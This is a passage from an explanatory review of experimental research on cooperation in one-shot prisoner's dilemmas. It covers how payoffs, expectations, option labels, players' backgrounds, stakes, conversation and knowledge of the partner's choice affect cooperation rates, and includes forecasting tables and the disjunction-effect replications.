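EFF is the only index with a significant effect in all the experiments, and the researchers call its effect robust. But among MTurk workers, the effect seems to depend on TEMPT. For those who played one game, raising EFF increased cooperation by 14 points when TEMPT was low (from game 5 to game 1, and from game 6 to game 2), but by only 3 points and zero when TEMPT was high. The workers who played all eight games showed the same pattern, with gains of 9 and 12 points at low TEMPT and changes of 2 and −2 points at high TEMPT. Only the students responded to EFF at both levels of TEMPT. So if T is much larger than R, as it is in the standard example, making mutual cooperation better may not increase cooperation much.

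It is less certain why EFF matters, since the experiments weren't designed to test explanations. People who dislike unequal outcomes will be drawn to the two results in which both players earn the same, and the better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection, the more strongly they will be drawn to cooperate. Others may want the pair to earn as much as possible, or think of the partner as a teammate. Some may feel that their own cooperation makes the partner's more likely.

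### What the players expected

Payoffs also affect what people expect their partners to do. Gächter and colleagues asked each participant to estimate the chance that their partner would cooperate. They didn't pay for accuracy, because players paid for both their choice and their estimate could use one to insure against the other. On average, the estimates missed the actual cooperation rate by 25 percentage points among the students, 27 among the workers who played eight games and 31 among the workers who played one.

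Among people facing the same payoffs, those who put their partner's chance of cooperating 10 points higher were nevertheless four to six points more likely to cooperate. The 32 people who cooperated in exactly four of their eight games put that chance at 61% on average in the games where they cooperated and 46% in the games where they defected.

The researchers used these relationships to estimate how much of the EFF effect came from expectations. Among students, raising EFF by 0.1 increased the estimates by 1.55 points, and each extra point went with a 0.58-point higher chance of cooperating. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 points, so expectations account for about 37% of the total 2.45-point rise in cooperation. The same calculation gives 23% for the workers who played eight games and 15% for those who played one.

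This assumes that the estimates influence the choices, but the two could also be linked by social projection, where people expect others to choose as they do. To check whether payoffs affect expectations directly, Charness and colleagues paid 199 students who never played the game to guess how many of the original players had cooperated. Their average guesses rose with R, from 46% at $3 to 53%, 56% and 63%, so payoffs change expectations even in people who have no choice of their own to project. (The guesses were much too high where cooperation was rare, since the true rate at $3 was 23%.) Among the students who played, only one of the 24 who expected a cooperation rate below 10% cooperated, while all 12 who expected 90% or more did.

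### The effect of the label "A"

In the one-game study, the name of the option mattered more than any payoff. Gächter and colleagues called the two choices "A" and "B" and randomized which one meant cooperating. Workers were 31 points less likely to cooperate when cooperating was "B". Overall, 55% cooperated, so the rate was roughly 70% when cooperating was "A" and 40% when it was "B". Workers' estimates of their partner's cooperation were 55 points higher when cooperating was "A", as they would be if the average worker gave the partner a 77% chance of choosing "A" whatever it stood for.

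Some workers may have clicked the first option because they were in a hurry. Others may have chosen "A" because it seemed the obvious option and they expected their partner to choose it too. The label had no further effect on choices once the researchers accounted for workers' estimates of what others would choose. This is consistent with the second explanation, but also with workers answering both questions carelessly.

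People who pick "A" regardless of the payoffs would make the payoffs look less important than they are. Because the labels were random, these people would cooperate half the time in every game, pulling each rate towards 50%. If 31% of the workers did this, the whole EFF effect would come from the other 69%, and their response would be about 45% stronger than the average. That is close to the response of the Nottingham students, whose choices didn't depend on the label.

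In every version of the game Charness's students played, the cooperative choice was labeled "A". The label may have raised all four cooperation rates somewhat, but it can't explain why they rose with R.

### Predicting the rate for the standard example

Mengel's equation gives this estimate for the standard example:

0.370 − 0.255 × 1 + 0.003 × 0.4 + 0.291 × 0.67 ≈ 0.31

The equation therefore predicts that about 31% of players will cooperate. The estimate changes with the set of games included. The version for the 66 games with T > R > P > S gives 34%, and the version for the 36 games that meet both conditions gives 26%. The original equation explains only about 35% of the variation between games, even in the data it was fitted to.

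Game 4 in the Gächter experiments offers a more direct check because its payoffs, divided by 160, are almost the same as those in the standard example (T = 5, R = 3.13, P = 1.25 and S = 0.13). Mengel's equation predicts a cooperation rate of 32% for this game. The actual rates were 38% among students, 40% among the workers who played all eight games and 53% among those who played one. Over all eight games, the equation predicts an average of 30%, and the actual averages for the same three groups were 37%, 49% and 55%.

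One likely reason is that Mengel's data include sessions of many games against changing partners, in which cooperation tends to fall. The 31% figure is therefore probably too low for someone who plays only once. The Charness results also suggest a higher rate. Cooperation was 34% at a K-index of 0.33 and 51% at 0.50, and a straight line between them gives about 40% at K = 0.4. For the standard example, 40% to 50% seems a more reasonable guess, though the rate in a single experiment could easily be 15 points above or below that.

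Payoffs explain only a small part of the differences in cooperation rates between experiments, so no payoff index can narrow down the expected rate much. In *Institutions and Cooperation*, the K-index had a clear but modest effect. Raising K from 0.2 to 0.6 would increase a cooperation rate near 50% by about nine percentage points. In games where the players could talk to each other, the effect was only about two points.

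### Selfishness and noise

If players cared only about their own money, none would cooperate at any level of R. If they chose at random, or made mistakes unrelated to the payoffs, some would cooperate, but the rate would be the same at every level of R. A mixture of selfish and random players would also produce a constant rate. The rise from 23% to 60% in the Charness experiment therefore rules out all of these explanations.

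Two results count against the idea that people are selfish but make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. That idea could explain a rise in cooperation with R, since cooperating with a cooperator costs a player $4 when R is $3 and only $1 when R is $6. But in the usual models of such errors, people still choose the better option more often than the worse one, so cooperation should never exceed half. In the one-game study, about 800 people played the four games with high EFF, and an average of 59% cooperated. People who always click on "A" can't explain that, because they would cooperate only half the time. Raising T also makes it more expensive to cooperate by mistake, yet it didn't change how often the workers who played one game cooperated.

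People's choices are partly noisy. Gächter and colleagues counted how often people's choices went against the payoffs, for example by cooperating in a game with high TEMPT and defecting in the otherwise identical game with low TEMPT. For each index, between 30% and 43% of participants did this at least once in the four possible comparisons. If everyone had tossed a coin in every game, 68% would have. The actual share was lower partly because some people never changed their choice. Among the students, 25% defected in all eight games and 8% cooperated in all of them. Among the MTurk workers, 17% always defected and 13% always cooperated. Of those who switched, roughly half went against the payoffs at least once on any given index.

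## How the players, the stakes, the wording and experience change the rate

Two groups playing for the same payoffs can cooperate at very different rates. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had 267 students play with T = $3, R = $2, P = $1 and S = $0. Economics majors cooperated in 40% of their games and other students in 61%.

### Who is playing

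The students met in groups of three and talked. Each then went to a separate room and chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Everyone received a single payment that combined their earnings from both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. In the version that let students make unenforceable promises to cooperate, economics majors cooperated 71% of the time and the others 74%. In the versions that ruled out promises, the rates were 28% and 53%.

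Economics majors are more likely than other students to be men, and men in this experiment were about 24 percentage points less likely to cooperate than women. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues still found economics majors 17 points less likely to cooperate. Pessimism about partners doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. In a separate questionnaire, 58% of the students in an economics course said they would defect even if they were certain their partner would cooperate, compared with 34% of other students.

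Economics courses might teach people to defect, or people who would defect anyway might choose economics. In the versions without promises, students of other subjects cooperated 46% of the time in their first two years and 60% in their last two, while the rate for economics majors rose only from 26% to 30%. Frank and colleagues take this smaller rise as a sign that the courses have some effect. But the groups were already 20 points apart in the first two years, so much of the difference probably comes from who chooses the subject. Ifcher and Zarghamee, in a later review, also count the game results as evidence of selection. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) accept that economics students play less cooperatively, but their subtitle urges readers to judge people by their actions and not by their play in games. That is a fair warning about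 drawing conclusions for everyday life, though how students play is still what matters for predicting a game.

Real prisoners may cooperate more than students do. Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared female inmates in Germany with female students. Two players who cooperated got 7 points each and two who defected got 3 each, while a defector got 9 against a cooperator, who got 1. The inmates played for coffee and cigarettes and the students for cash of equal value, according to the magazine Reason. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (2013), 55% of the inmates and 37% of the students cooperated when both players chose at the same time. (Reason gives 56% for the inmates. The true figure may be 25 of 45, or 55.6%.)

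The gap between inmates and students is less solid than the headlines suggested. The experiment had only 90 inmates and 92 students, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in Public Radio East's *The Prisoner's Dilemma Tests Women In And Out Of Jail* (2013). If half of each group played the simultaneous version, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to almost 40 percentage points. When one player chose first and the other responded, 63% of the students who went first cooperated, a higher rate than among the inmates who went first. Averaged over both versions, inmates and students cooperated about equally often. Khadjavi and Lange also warned that inmates are more likely to run into their fellow participants afterwards, so the game was not quite one-shot for them.

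People with higher intelligence test scores also seem to defect more. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, expected this result because they think evolution did not prepare the human brain for anonymous encounters, and that intelligent people more easily understand why defecting gives a higher payoff in them. Their explanation is one version of the common objection that people who cooperate in one-shot games are making a mistake.

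### Higher stakes

*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports that people in laboratory experiments mostly don't act more selfishly when more money is at stake, although economists often expect them to. Researchers have run games in low-income countries for as much as several months' wages, and behaviour generally did not change. The main exception is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People accept worse offers there when the sums are large. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which is mainly about AI models, also summarises human experiments and notes that higher pay reduces the variability of behaviour more often than it changes the average.

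Van den Assem and his colleagues looked for an effect of stakes at much larger sums in *Golden Balls*, a British split-or-steal game show. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median £4,300 and the largest £100,150. Of the 574 finalists in 287 episodes, 52.8% chose to split.

When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73.4% of finalists split. As jackpots grew, the rate fell to about 45% and stayed there, and above £1,500 the size of the jackpot had no statistically significant effect. Median weekly pay in Britain was £397 at the time, so finalists were treating more than a week's wages as a small sum. What they considered small depended on what they might have won. In the early episodes, doubling the largest jackpot there could have been raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points for the same actual jackpot. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had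 watched the show and knew what a typical jackpot was.

This is weaker evidence about the standard dilemma than its size suggests. Splitting carries no risk in this game, and the pair wins the full jackpot whether both split or only one steals. The finalists had also talked to each other first, and some may have cooperated to look good on television. In other game shows with a similar ending, researchers found that larger stakes made practically no difference to cooperation in the United States and slightly increased it in the Netherlands.

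The two finalists' choices were weakly related. Both split in 31% of the episodes, one did in 44%, and neither did in 25%. Finalists who split therefore faced another splitter about 58% of the time, while those who stole faced a splitter about 47% of the time. Van den Assem and colleagues consider this difference small, given that both finalists were playing for the same jackpot.

### The name of the game

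In the best-known experiment on wording, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The name affected how people played from the first round. People who knew the players badly underestimated this effect when they predicted the players' behavior, and their predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

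Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, list the size of this effect in later studies. With 48 players, Liberman and colleagues found that cooperation was 34.6 points higher under the "Community" name. Three later experiments compared a "Community" label with a business label in a prisoner's dilemma that people played once:

| Experiment | Players | Effect of the "Community" label |
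|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) | 448 | +18.5 points |
| Columbus and colleagues (2020) | 204 | +10.7 points |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) | 52 | −8.9 points |

The average, weighted by the number of players, is about 14 points, well under half the original effect. The smallest experiment is weak evidence either way, since chance alone could easily shift a difference between two groups of 26 people by 25 points. The labels had weaker effects in public goods games with three or more players, and none of the five studies Bernold and colleagues list found an effect significant at the usual 5% level. In their own experiment, with 188 people in Zurich, the label made no difference in a public goods game played once.

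Business labels may lower cooperation more than friendly ones raise it. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020) cites an earlier experiment by Christoph Engel and David Rand in which people cooperated more under cooperative wording than under competitive wording, and those who read neutral instructions behaved like those who read the cooperative ones. Most laboratory games use neutral instructions, so a forecaster should probably lower the estimate for a game that sounds like business, and raise it little or not at all for one that sounds friendly.

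The label could make people want to cooperate, or it could make them expect others to. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested this by removing the need to guess what the other player would do. The effect of the label disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own choice, and when one player moved first and the other could see the move. If the word "community" simply made people kinder, it should have worked in those games too. Goerg and colleagues report a similar pattern for instructions that describe the same choice as giving or as taking. The wording changed choices and expectations in the prisoner's dilemma, but had no effect in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say.

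If labels work through expectations, they can also backfire. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a working paper on a repeated game in which one player contributed before the others, reports higher contributions under the "Wall Street" name. The difference vanished after adjusting for what players expected of each other. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reports the lowest contributions when "Community" appeared together with the neutral terms "first mover" and "second mover", mainly because leaders gave less.

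Eriksson and Strimling found in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* that people bring their own associations to a game without a label, and that these matter about as much as a label does. If the game reminds one person of teamwork and another of paying taxes, they are playing somewhat different games. Some of the unexplained variation between experiments could come from this, because students in different places will have different associations.

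### Talking first

Conversation has a larger effect than any other influence on this list. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 comparisons of games with and without communication and found an average effect of d = 1.01, a large gap of about one standard deviation between the two groups. For a choice between two options, a common conversion makes this equivalent to cooperation rising from about 29% to 71%. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21, roughly 25% to 75%) than for written messages (d = 0.46, roughly 40% to 60%).

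Talk could work in several ways. Meeting someone might make it harder to harm them. It might help people recognise who is going to cooperate, which matters to anyone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators. Or it might let people make promises that they then dislike breaking. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, separated these explanations with 334 people in Amsterdam, who played once with T = 12, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. Each pair played under one of four conditions:

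- In the baseline condition, the two met in silence for ten seconds, but only after choosing.
- In the silent condition, they had the same ten-second meeting before choosing.
- In the restricted condition, they talked for two minutes before choosing, but could not say anything that would become a lie if they then defected (or cooperated).
- In the unrestricted condition, they talked freely for two minutes.

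The baseline included a meeting so that players in every condition knew they would have to face their partner. The cooperation rate was 21% in the baseline, slightly higher in the silent condition, 43% with restricted talk and 77% with free talk. Seeing the partner's face therefore had almost no effect, while two minutes of conversation without promises roughly doubled cooperation.

Promises accounted for the rest, partly because most people kept them, so a promise helped the partner judge whether cooperating was safe. Using what the players said they expected, He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the 56-point rise (about 41 points) to recognising cooperative partners, and 26% (about 15 points) to people feeling bound by what they had said. Players who behaved selfishly in a separate test cooperated much less than the others in the baseline condition, but this difference shrank or disappeared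 once people could talk.

*Golden Balls* doesn't fit this account well. Finalists could talk freely before choosing, and 53% explicitly promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split, which makes a promise the best single predictor of a contestant's choice. Yet finalists who heard a promise were, if anything, slightly less likely to split. Finalists whose opponent had tried to vote them off the show were about 21 points less likely to split, though only 28 were in that position. An opponent's earlier lies about their money made no difference, perhaps because contestants see such lies as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. People who expect lies may not find promises useful, which would explain why free talk produced 77% cooperation in Amsterdam and much less on television.

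### Repeated play with strangers

Cooperation usually falls when people play many one-shot games against changing partners and see the results. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, it fell from 38% to 22%. Bernold and colleagues had groups of four play a public goods game for ten rounds, changing the groups each round. Contributions dropped steeply when the game was called "Wall Street", although the name had not affected how the same people played a single game beforehand.

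The players might be learning that defecting pays more, but they might also be learning about each other. Suppose some of the Cooper players got a warm glow from cooperating worth 300 points, so they preferred to cooperate only if their partner's chance of cooperating was above one third. A cooperation rate of 38% is just high enough. If a few other players stop cooperating and the rate drops below one third, these players will all start to defect, even though nobody's understanding or values have changed, and their defections will lower the rate further.

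Two findings suggest that personal experience of being exploited matters more than knowledge of the game. Over the two and a half years of *Golden Balls*, contestants could watch a growing number of finals on television and see almost half of the players steal, but the cooperation rate showed no trend. The students and MTurk workers who played eight games for Gächter and colleagues didn't learn the results, so they didn't know whether they had been exploited. The workers still cooperated 49% of the time, compared with 55% for those who played one game. Both comparisons are imperfect, because watching the game is different from playing it and the two groups of workers were different people.

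### Confusion and habit

Some researchers suspect that one-shot cooperation doesn't reflect a real preference. Participants may misunderstand the instructions, choose carelessly or, as Charness and colleagues suggest, follow habits from ordinary life.

Careless choices are common on some of the sites where researchers recruit participants. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, included games in which the selfish choice was also the best one for both players, so nobody who understood them had a reason to choose anything else. They estimate that noisy behaviour accounted for 60% of the observations on MTurk and 19% on Prolific.

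A little arithmetic shows how much cooperation carelessness could produce. Suppose that a share n of the players choose as if by tossing a coin, and the rest cooperate at a rate a. The cooperation rate is then

c = n/2 + (1 − n)a

If 60% of players were careless and tossed coins (n = 60%), they alone would produce a cooperation rate of 30%. Cooper's 22% in the last ten games could arise if 44% of the players tossed coins and everyone else defected. But coin-tossing alone can't produce a rate above 50%, and 55% of the MTurk workers who played one game for Gächter and colleagues cooperated. If 60% of them were tossing coins, the other 40% must have cooperated about 62% of the time. Carelessness therefore explains low rates of cooperation much better than high ones.

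Confusion can also be systematic, since someone who misreads the table might believe that cooperating earns more. Frank and colleagues guarded against this by briefing the students at length and checking their understanding with a questionnaire at the end. Students outside economics still cooperated in more than half of their choices in the versions without promises. In Khadjavi and Lange's game, about 60% of inmates and students cooperated when they knew that their partner had cooperated, and all but one defected when they knew that their partner had defected. People who didn't understand the payoffs are unlikely to have distinguished so sharply between the two cases.

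Kanazawa and Fontaine's result is the best evidence that cooperating is a mistake, since people who understand the game better should defect more if it is. But *Golden Balls* finalists with a degree or similar experience were about nine percentage points more likely to split than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the Frank experiment, cooperation rose by about seven percentage points with each year of study. Neither finding fits the view that people stop cooperating once they are intelligent or educated enough to understand the game.

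The effect of habit is harder to test. David Rand and colleagues proposed that people's intuitive response is to cooperate, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that they become more selfish when they stop to think. In 2012 they reported more cooperation from people who had to decide quickly. A large preregistered replication by several laboratories in 2017 found no such effect.

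Researchers have since pooled 82 experiments, with 29,315 participants, that tried to make people rely on intuition. The experiments imposed a time limit, gave people something else to think about, tired them out or asked them to trust their feelings. On average, they raised cooperation by 2.2 points. Most of that came from six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason, where the effect was about 15 points larger than in the time-limit experiments. That instruction may work by suggesting that the experimenter wants people to be nice. Without those six, the average effect was one point and not statistically significant. An experimenter would need about 50,000 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

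(An earlier pooled analysis by Rand had found about six points, but it left out people who failed to follow the instructions, for example by missing the deadline. Those who manage to answer in time may differ from those who don't, so dropping the slow ones can create a difference that the time limit didn't cause.)

This counts against the idea that cooperation is a reflex that thinking corrects, but cooperation could still be a habit that survives thinking. Someone who has learned over a lifetime that defecting on people turns out badly may still believe it after a minute's reflection. Cooperation falls as people play more games, as one would expect if they were slowly unlearning such a habit, though disappointed conditional cooperators would produce the same decline. Whether the partner is present seems to matter little. In *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments*,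 1,238 people cooperated about as often whether or not the researchers matched them with a partner before they decided and gave them the result at once.

For someone trying to predict a partner's choice, this argument mostly doesn't matter, because cooperation gives the other player the same payoff whether it comes from a mistake, habit or kindness. The reason matters only when conditions change, since practice and better instructions should remove confusion but not necessarily kindness.

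### Which influences should change a forecast

True cooperation rates vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a factor that shifts the rate by only one or two points is useless for predicting a particular game, however precisely researchers have measured its effect.

| Influence | Approximate change in cooperation | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation face to face | +40 to +56 points | Large in many experiments, but *Golden Balls* finalists who talked still cooperated only 53% of the time |
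| Written messages | +20 | An average over varied games |
| Economics majors instead of other students | −17 | One experiment, after adjustment, and no gap when students could make promises |
| Ten to twenty earlier games with strangers | −16 | The decline appears in many experiments, but its size varies |
| "Community" instead of a business label | +14 | Three experiments that disagree about the direction |
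| Inmates instead of students | +18 | Could be zero |
| Jackpots above £1,500 instead of below £500 | −28 | One television show, and laboratory studies mostly find no effect |
| Time pressure and similar methods | +1 | Many experiments, and could be zero |

A reasonable forecast for anonymous strangers in the standard example was 40% to 50%. If the players are economics students who can't talk, about 30% is better. For a group that has already played twenty games with changing partners, 20% to 30% is reasonable. If the two players can talk freely for a few minutes, 70% to 80% is more likely, unless they have reason to expect lies. A "Community" label justifies a small adjustment at most, and larger stakes don't justify any adjustment until the sums reach hundreds of dollars.

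These adjustments can't simply be added together. Subtracting 17 points for economics students and then adding 50 for conversation would give the wrong rate, because the economics students in the Frank experiment cooperated almost as often as everyone else once they could make promises.

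## What people do when they know the other player's choice

Most of the players described so far had to guess what their partner would do. In the best-known experiment where players were sometimes told their partner's choice, they cooperated less often when they knew it, whether the partner had cooperated or defected, than when they did not.

### The experiment by Shafir and Tversky

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported this result in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Eighty people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer for real payoffs. Each game was against a different unknown player, and nobody learned any results along the way (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, *Reason-based choice*, 1993).

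Players faced each game in three forms. In one, the player didn't know the partner's choice, as in an ordinary one-shot game. In another, the player learned before choosing that the partner had cooperated, and in the third, that the partner had defected. The experimenters explained this information by telling players that chance had put them in a "bonus group", as *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes.

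Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew that the partner had defected and 16% when they knew that the partner had cooperated. When they didn't know, they cooperated 37% of the time. (*Eristic reasoning* gives this last figure as 37% of 444 participants. Since there were only 80 players, 444 is probably a count of games.)

The 37% is puzzling because a player who would defect against a cooperator, and would also defect against a defector, should defect without knowing the other player's choice. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, states more generally that anyone who prefers X to Y knowing that an event has happened, and also knowing that it has not, should prefer X to Y without knowing whether it happened.

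The principle doesn't assume selfishness. Suppose that, after counting guilt, kindness and everything else a player cares about, defecting is better by g against a cooperator and by h against a defector. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected advantage of defecting is

p × g + (1 − p) × h

which is positive at every p if g and h are both positive. Players who care enough about others may have a negative g or h, but they would then cooperate in at least one of the two known cases. Cooperation in those cases adds up to 19% at most. So at least 18 of the 37 percentage points must come from players who would have defected in both.

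### Whether the result breaks the laws of probability

Some researchers have interpreted the result as a violation of probability theory. By the law of total probability, the cooperation rate among players who don't know the other's choice should be a weighted average of the rates in the two known cases. It should therefore fall between 3% and 16%, but it was 37%. This interpretation has inspired models that borrow the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which two possibilities can interfere with each other. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) presents one such model.

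*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) points out that the argument treats every uninformed player as certain of what the partner will do, when real players may be unsure. Suppose 10% of players are certain the partner will defect, and they cooperate 3% of the time. Another 10% are certain the partner will cooperate, and they cooperate 16% of the time. The other 80% are unsure and cooperate 44% of the time. The overall rate is then 37%, which is consistent with the laws of probability.

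This removes the conflict with probability theory, but it doesn't explain why unsure people would cooperate more than people who are certain either way. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their model can reproduce any three rates strictly between zero and 100%, so it could have fitted the opposite result equally well.

### Explanations and what they predict

Shafir and Tversky suggested that some people engage in quasi-magical thinking, which means acting as if their own choice could influence their partner's, without really believing that it can. While they don't know the partner's choice, cooperating feels like a way to bring about mutual cooperation. Once they know it, there is nothing left to influence, so they defect.

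Tversky had found similar behaviour earlier. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was linked to a long life, although keeping an arm in cold water does not lengthen anyone's life. In a second experiment, with 315 students, more said they would vote after reading a theory that let them imagine their own vote would induce like-minded people to vote.

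Shafir and Tversky also gave players a computerised version of Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take one closed box, or that box plus another containing a guaranteed sum. The closed box holds a larger prize only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. The prize is already either there or not when the player chooses, yet 65% took only the closed box. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether such choices can be rational.

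Daley and Sadowski have since built a formal model of magical thinking, in which players behave as if their partner's likely choice varied with their own. Their *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”* (2016) shows that in prisoner's dilemmas this model is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity.

Another possibility is that people don't consider each of the other player's choices in turn. Tversky writes that people facing uncertainty are often reluctant to think through what each outcome would mean. They may never notice that they would defect either way. A few who have no clear view might choose almost at random, which would pull the cooperation rate towards 50% but not above it.

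Shafir and Tversky found the same pattern outside games. They asked 98 students to imagine having played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and to say whether they would play it again. If they had won the first time, 69% would play again, and if they had lost, 59% would, but only 36% would if they didn't know the result. A winner can afford a loss, and a loser wants the money back, but someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason to play again. When the researchers raised both possible first results by $400, so that everyone was ahead, about 70% accepted in every condition, which shows that uncertainty alone didn't put people off.

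According to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), people follow the sure-thing principle once they are aware of what they would choose in each case. This favours the idea that people fail to think the cases through, because quasi-magical thinkers might go on cooperating. They could know that they would defect in both cases and still feel that cooperating now would help.

(The gamble has not held up well, however. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated it with a similar problem about buying a holiday before learning an exam result. They found the original pattern for the holiday but not for the gamble.)

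Shafir and colleagues also suggest that knowing the partner's choice changes how players see the game. While the choice is unknown, the result depends on both players, which makes it easier to think about what would be best for the pair. Once players know it, the result depends on them alone, and the reasons for competing become more compelling. For this to explain the data, people would have to care about the joint outcome only while the partner's choice is unknown. If they always wanted to maximise the pair's earnings, they would also cooperate with a known cooperator, because in the standard example two cooperators earn $6 between them, compared with $5 for a cooperator and a defector.

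*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) summarises a related theory by Shu Li and John Taplin, in which players who don't know their partner's choice focus less on differences in their own payoffs and more on differences in their partner's. In the standard example, cooperating costs a player $1 or $2 and gives the partner an extra $3 or $4, so a player who looks mainly at the partner's payoffs will cooperate.

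### Replications

Moreira and Wichert collected results from four later studies by Croson; Li and Taplin; Busemeyer and colleagues; and Hristova and Grinberg. The table shows the studies' defection rates converted to cooperation rates and includes the 2026 experiment.

| Study | Partner known to defect | Partner known to cooperate | Partner's choice unknown | Unknown minus known to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
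| *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) | 3% | 16% | 37% | +21 |
| Croson (1999) | 33% | 68% | 70% | +2 |
| Li and Taplin (2002) | 18% | 23% | 28% | +5 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) | 9% | 16% | 34% | +18 |
| Hristova and Grinberg (2008) | 3% | 7% | 12% | +5 |
| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) | 20% | 30% | 36% | +6 |

Every replication found a gap in the same direction, but only one came close to the original 21 points. The others found gaps of two to six points.

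Croson's row isn't really comparable, because players in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* said what they expected their partner to do instead of being told what the partner had done. The 68% is the cooperation rate among players who expected cooperation, and they may have expected it because they were going to cooperate themselves. Expecting cooperation seems to have a very different effect from knowing about it, since only 16% of Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated when they knew their partner had.

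Li and Taplin's average combines mixed results. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven experiments whose averages match their row in the table. In four of them, people cooperated most when they didn't know the partner's choice. In one, they cooperated equally often when they didn't know and when they knew the partner had cooperated. In the other two, the rate for unknown choices fell between the rates for known cooperation and known defection, as expected under the sure-thing principle. The rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests groups of 30, so a gap of five percentage points would be a difference of one or two people.

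The 2026 experiment provides stronger evidence for the small gap. Seventy-two students each played 150 rounds, 50 of each kind in random order, with payoffs that changed slightly from round to round. Cooperation was 5.8 percentage points higher when players didn't know the partner's choice than when they knew the partner had cooperated, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. However, the partners weren't real, and the players may have suspected this. They also cooperated with known defectors 20% of the time, compared with 3% in the original, which could mean that many choices were careless.

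The researchers also measured response times and fitted a model that separates a player's initial leaning from how strongly the player is drawn to one option while deciding. Players' initial leaning towards cooperation was the same whether they didn't know the partner's choice or knew that the partner had cooperated, but the pull towards defection was weaker when they didn't know. This fits the view that the reasons for defecting are less compelling under uncertainty, though people who hadn't thought the cases through would probably show the same pattern.

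The effect was largest among players who were neither very selfish nor very generous in a separate test. This doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because people who nearly always defect or nearly always cooperate have little room to change.

### When the other player moves first

In Khadjavi and Lange's sequential game with German inmates and students, about 60% of second movers cooperated if the first player had cooperated, and almost none did if the first player had defected.

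We can estimate how common each type of player is from these two rates. Almost no one cooperated after a defection, so there were almost no unconditional cooperators. About 60% of players were conditional cooperators, and the remaining 40% or so were unconditional defectors.

Two other studies found similar results. In the questionnaire by Frank and colleagues, 66% of students outside economics and 42% of those in an economics course said they would cooperate if they were certain the other player would. These were only statements about what they would do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had 44 people play a public goods game and state how much they would give for each possible average gift by the others. Half gave more when the others gave more, and 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others' gifts rose to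 a certain point, then gave less.

Between 40% and 70% of people in these studies were willing to return cooperation, compared with 16% in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. The most likely reason for the difference is that players in that experiment learned their partner's choice through a leak. The partner hadn't expected anyone to see the choice, so there was no act of trust to repay. In a sequential game, a player who cooperates first knows that the other will see it and could take advantage, so defecting means betraying someone who took a risk on you. Calling the leaked information a "bonus" may also have suggested to players that they should use it to earn more.

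Khadjavi and Lange's payoffs (T = 9, R = 7, P = 3, S = 1) may also have encouraged cooperation, because a player who returned it gave up 2 points to give the partner 6 more. Repetition is another possible cause, since Shafir and Tversky's players met many anonymous partners in a row and may have come to treat the games as puzzles. No one has shown that any single difference between the experiments produced the gap.

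### Selfishness, reciprocity and magical thinking

The choices of players who move second are the cleanest evidence of reciprocity. Once the first player has cooperated, the second can't change that choice and earns more by defecting, so neither selfishness nor magical thinking can explain why the second player would cooperate.

Khadjavi and Lange's payoffs also rule out simple kindness as the main motive. Cooperating lowered a player's earnings by 2 points and raised the partner's by 6, whether the partner had cooperated or defected. Someone who valued each of the partner's points at a fixed rate, or who got a fixed warm glow from cooperating, would therefore have made the same choice either way. But about 60% cooperated when the partner had cooperated, and almost nobody did when the partner had defected. These players must have cared about how the partner had behaved, or about ending up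 with equal earnings.

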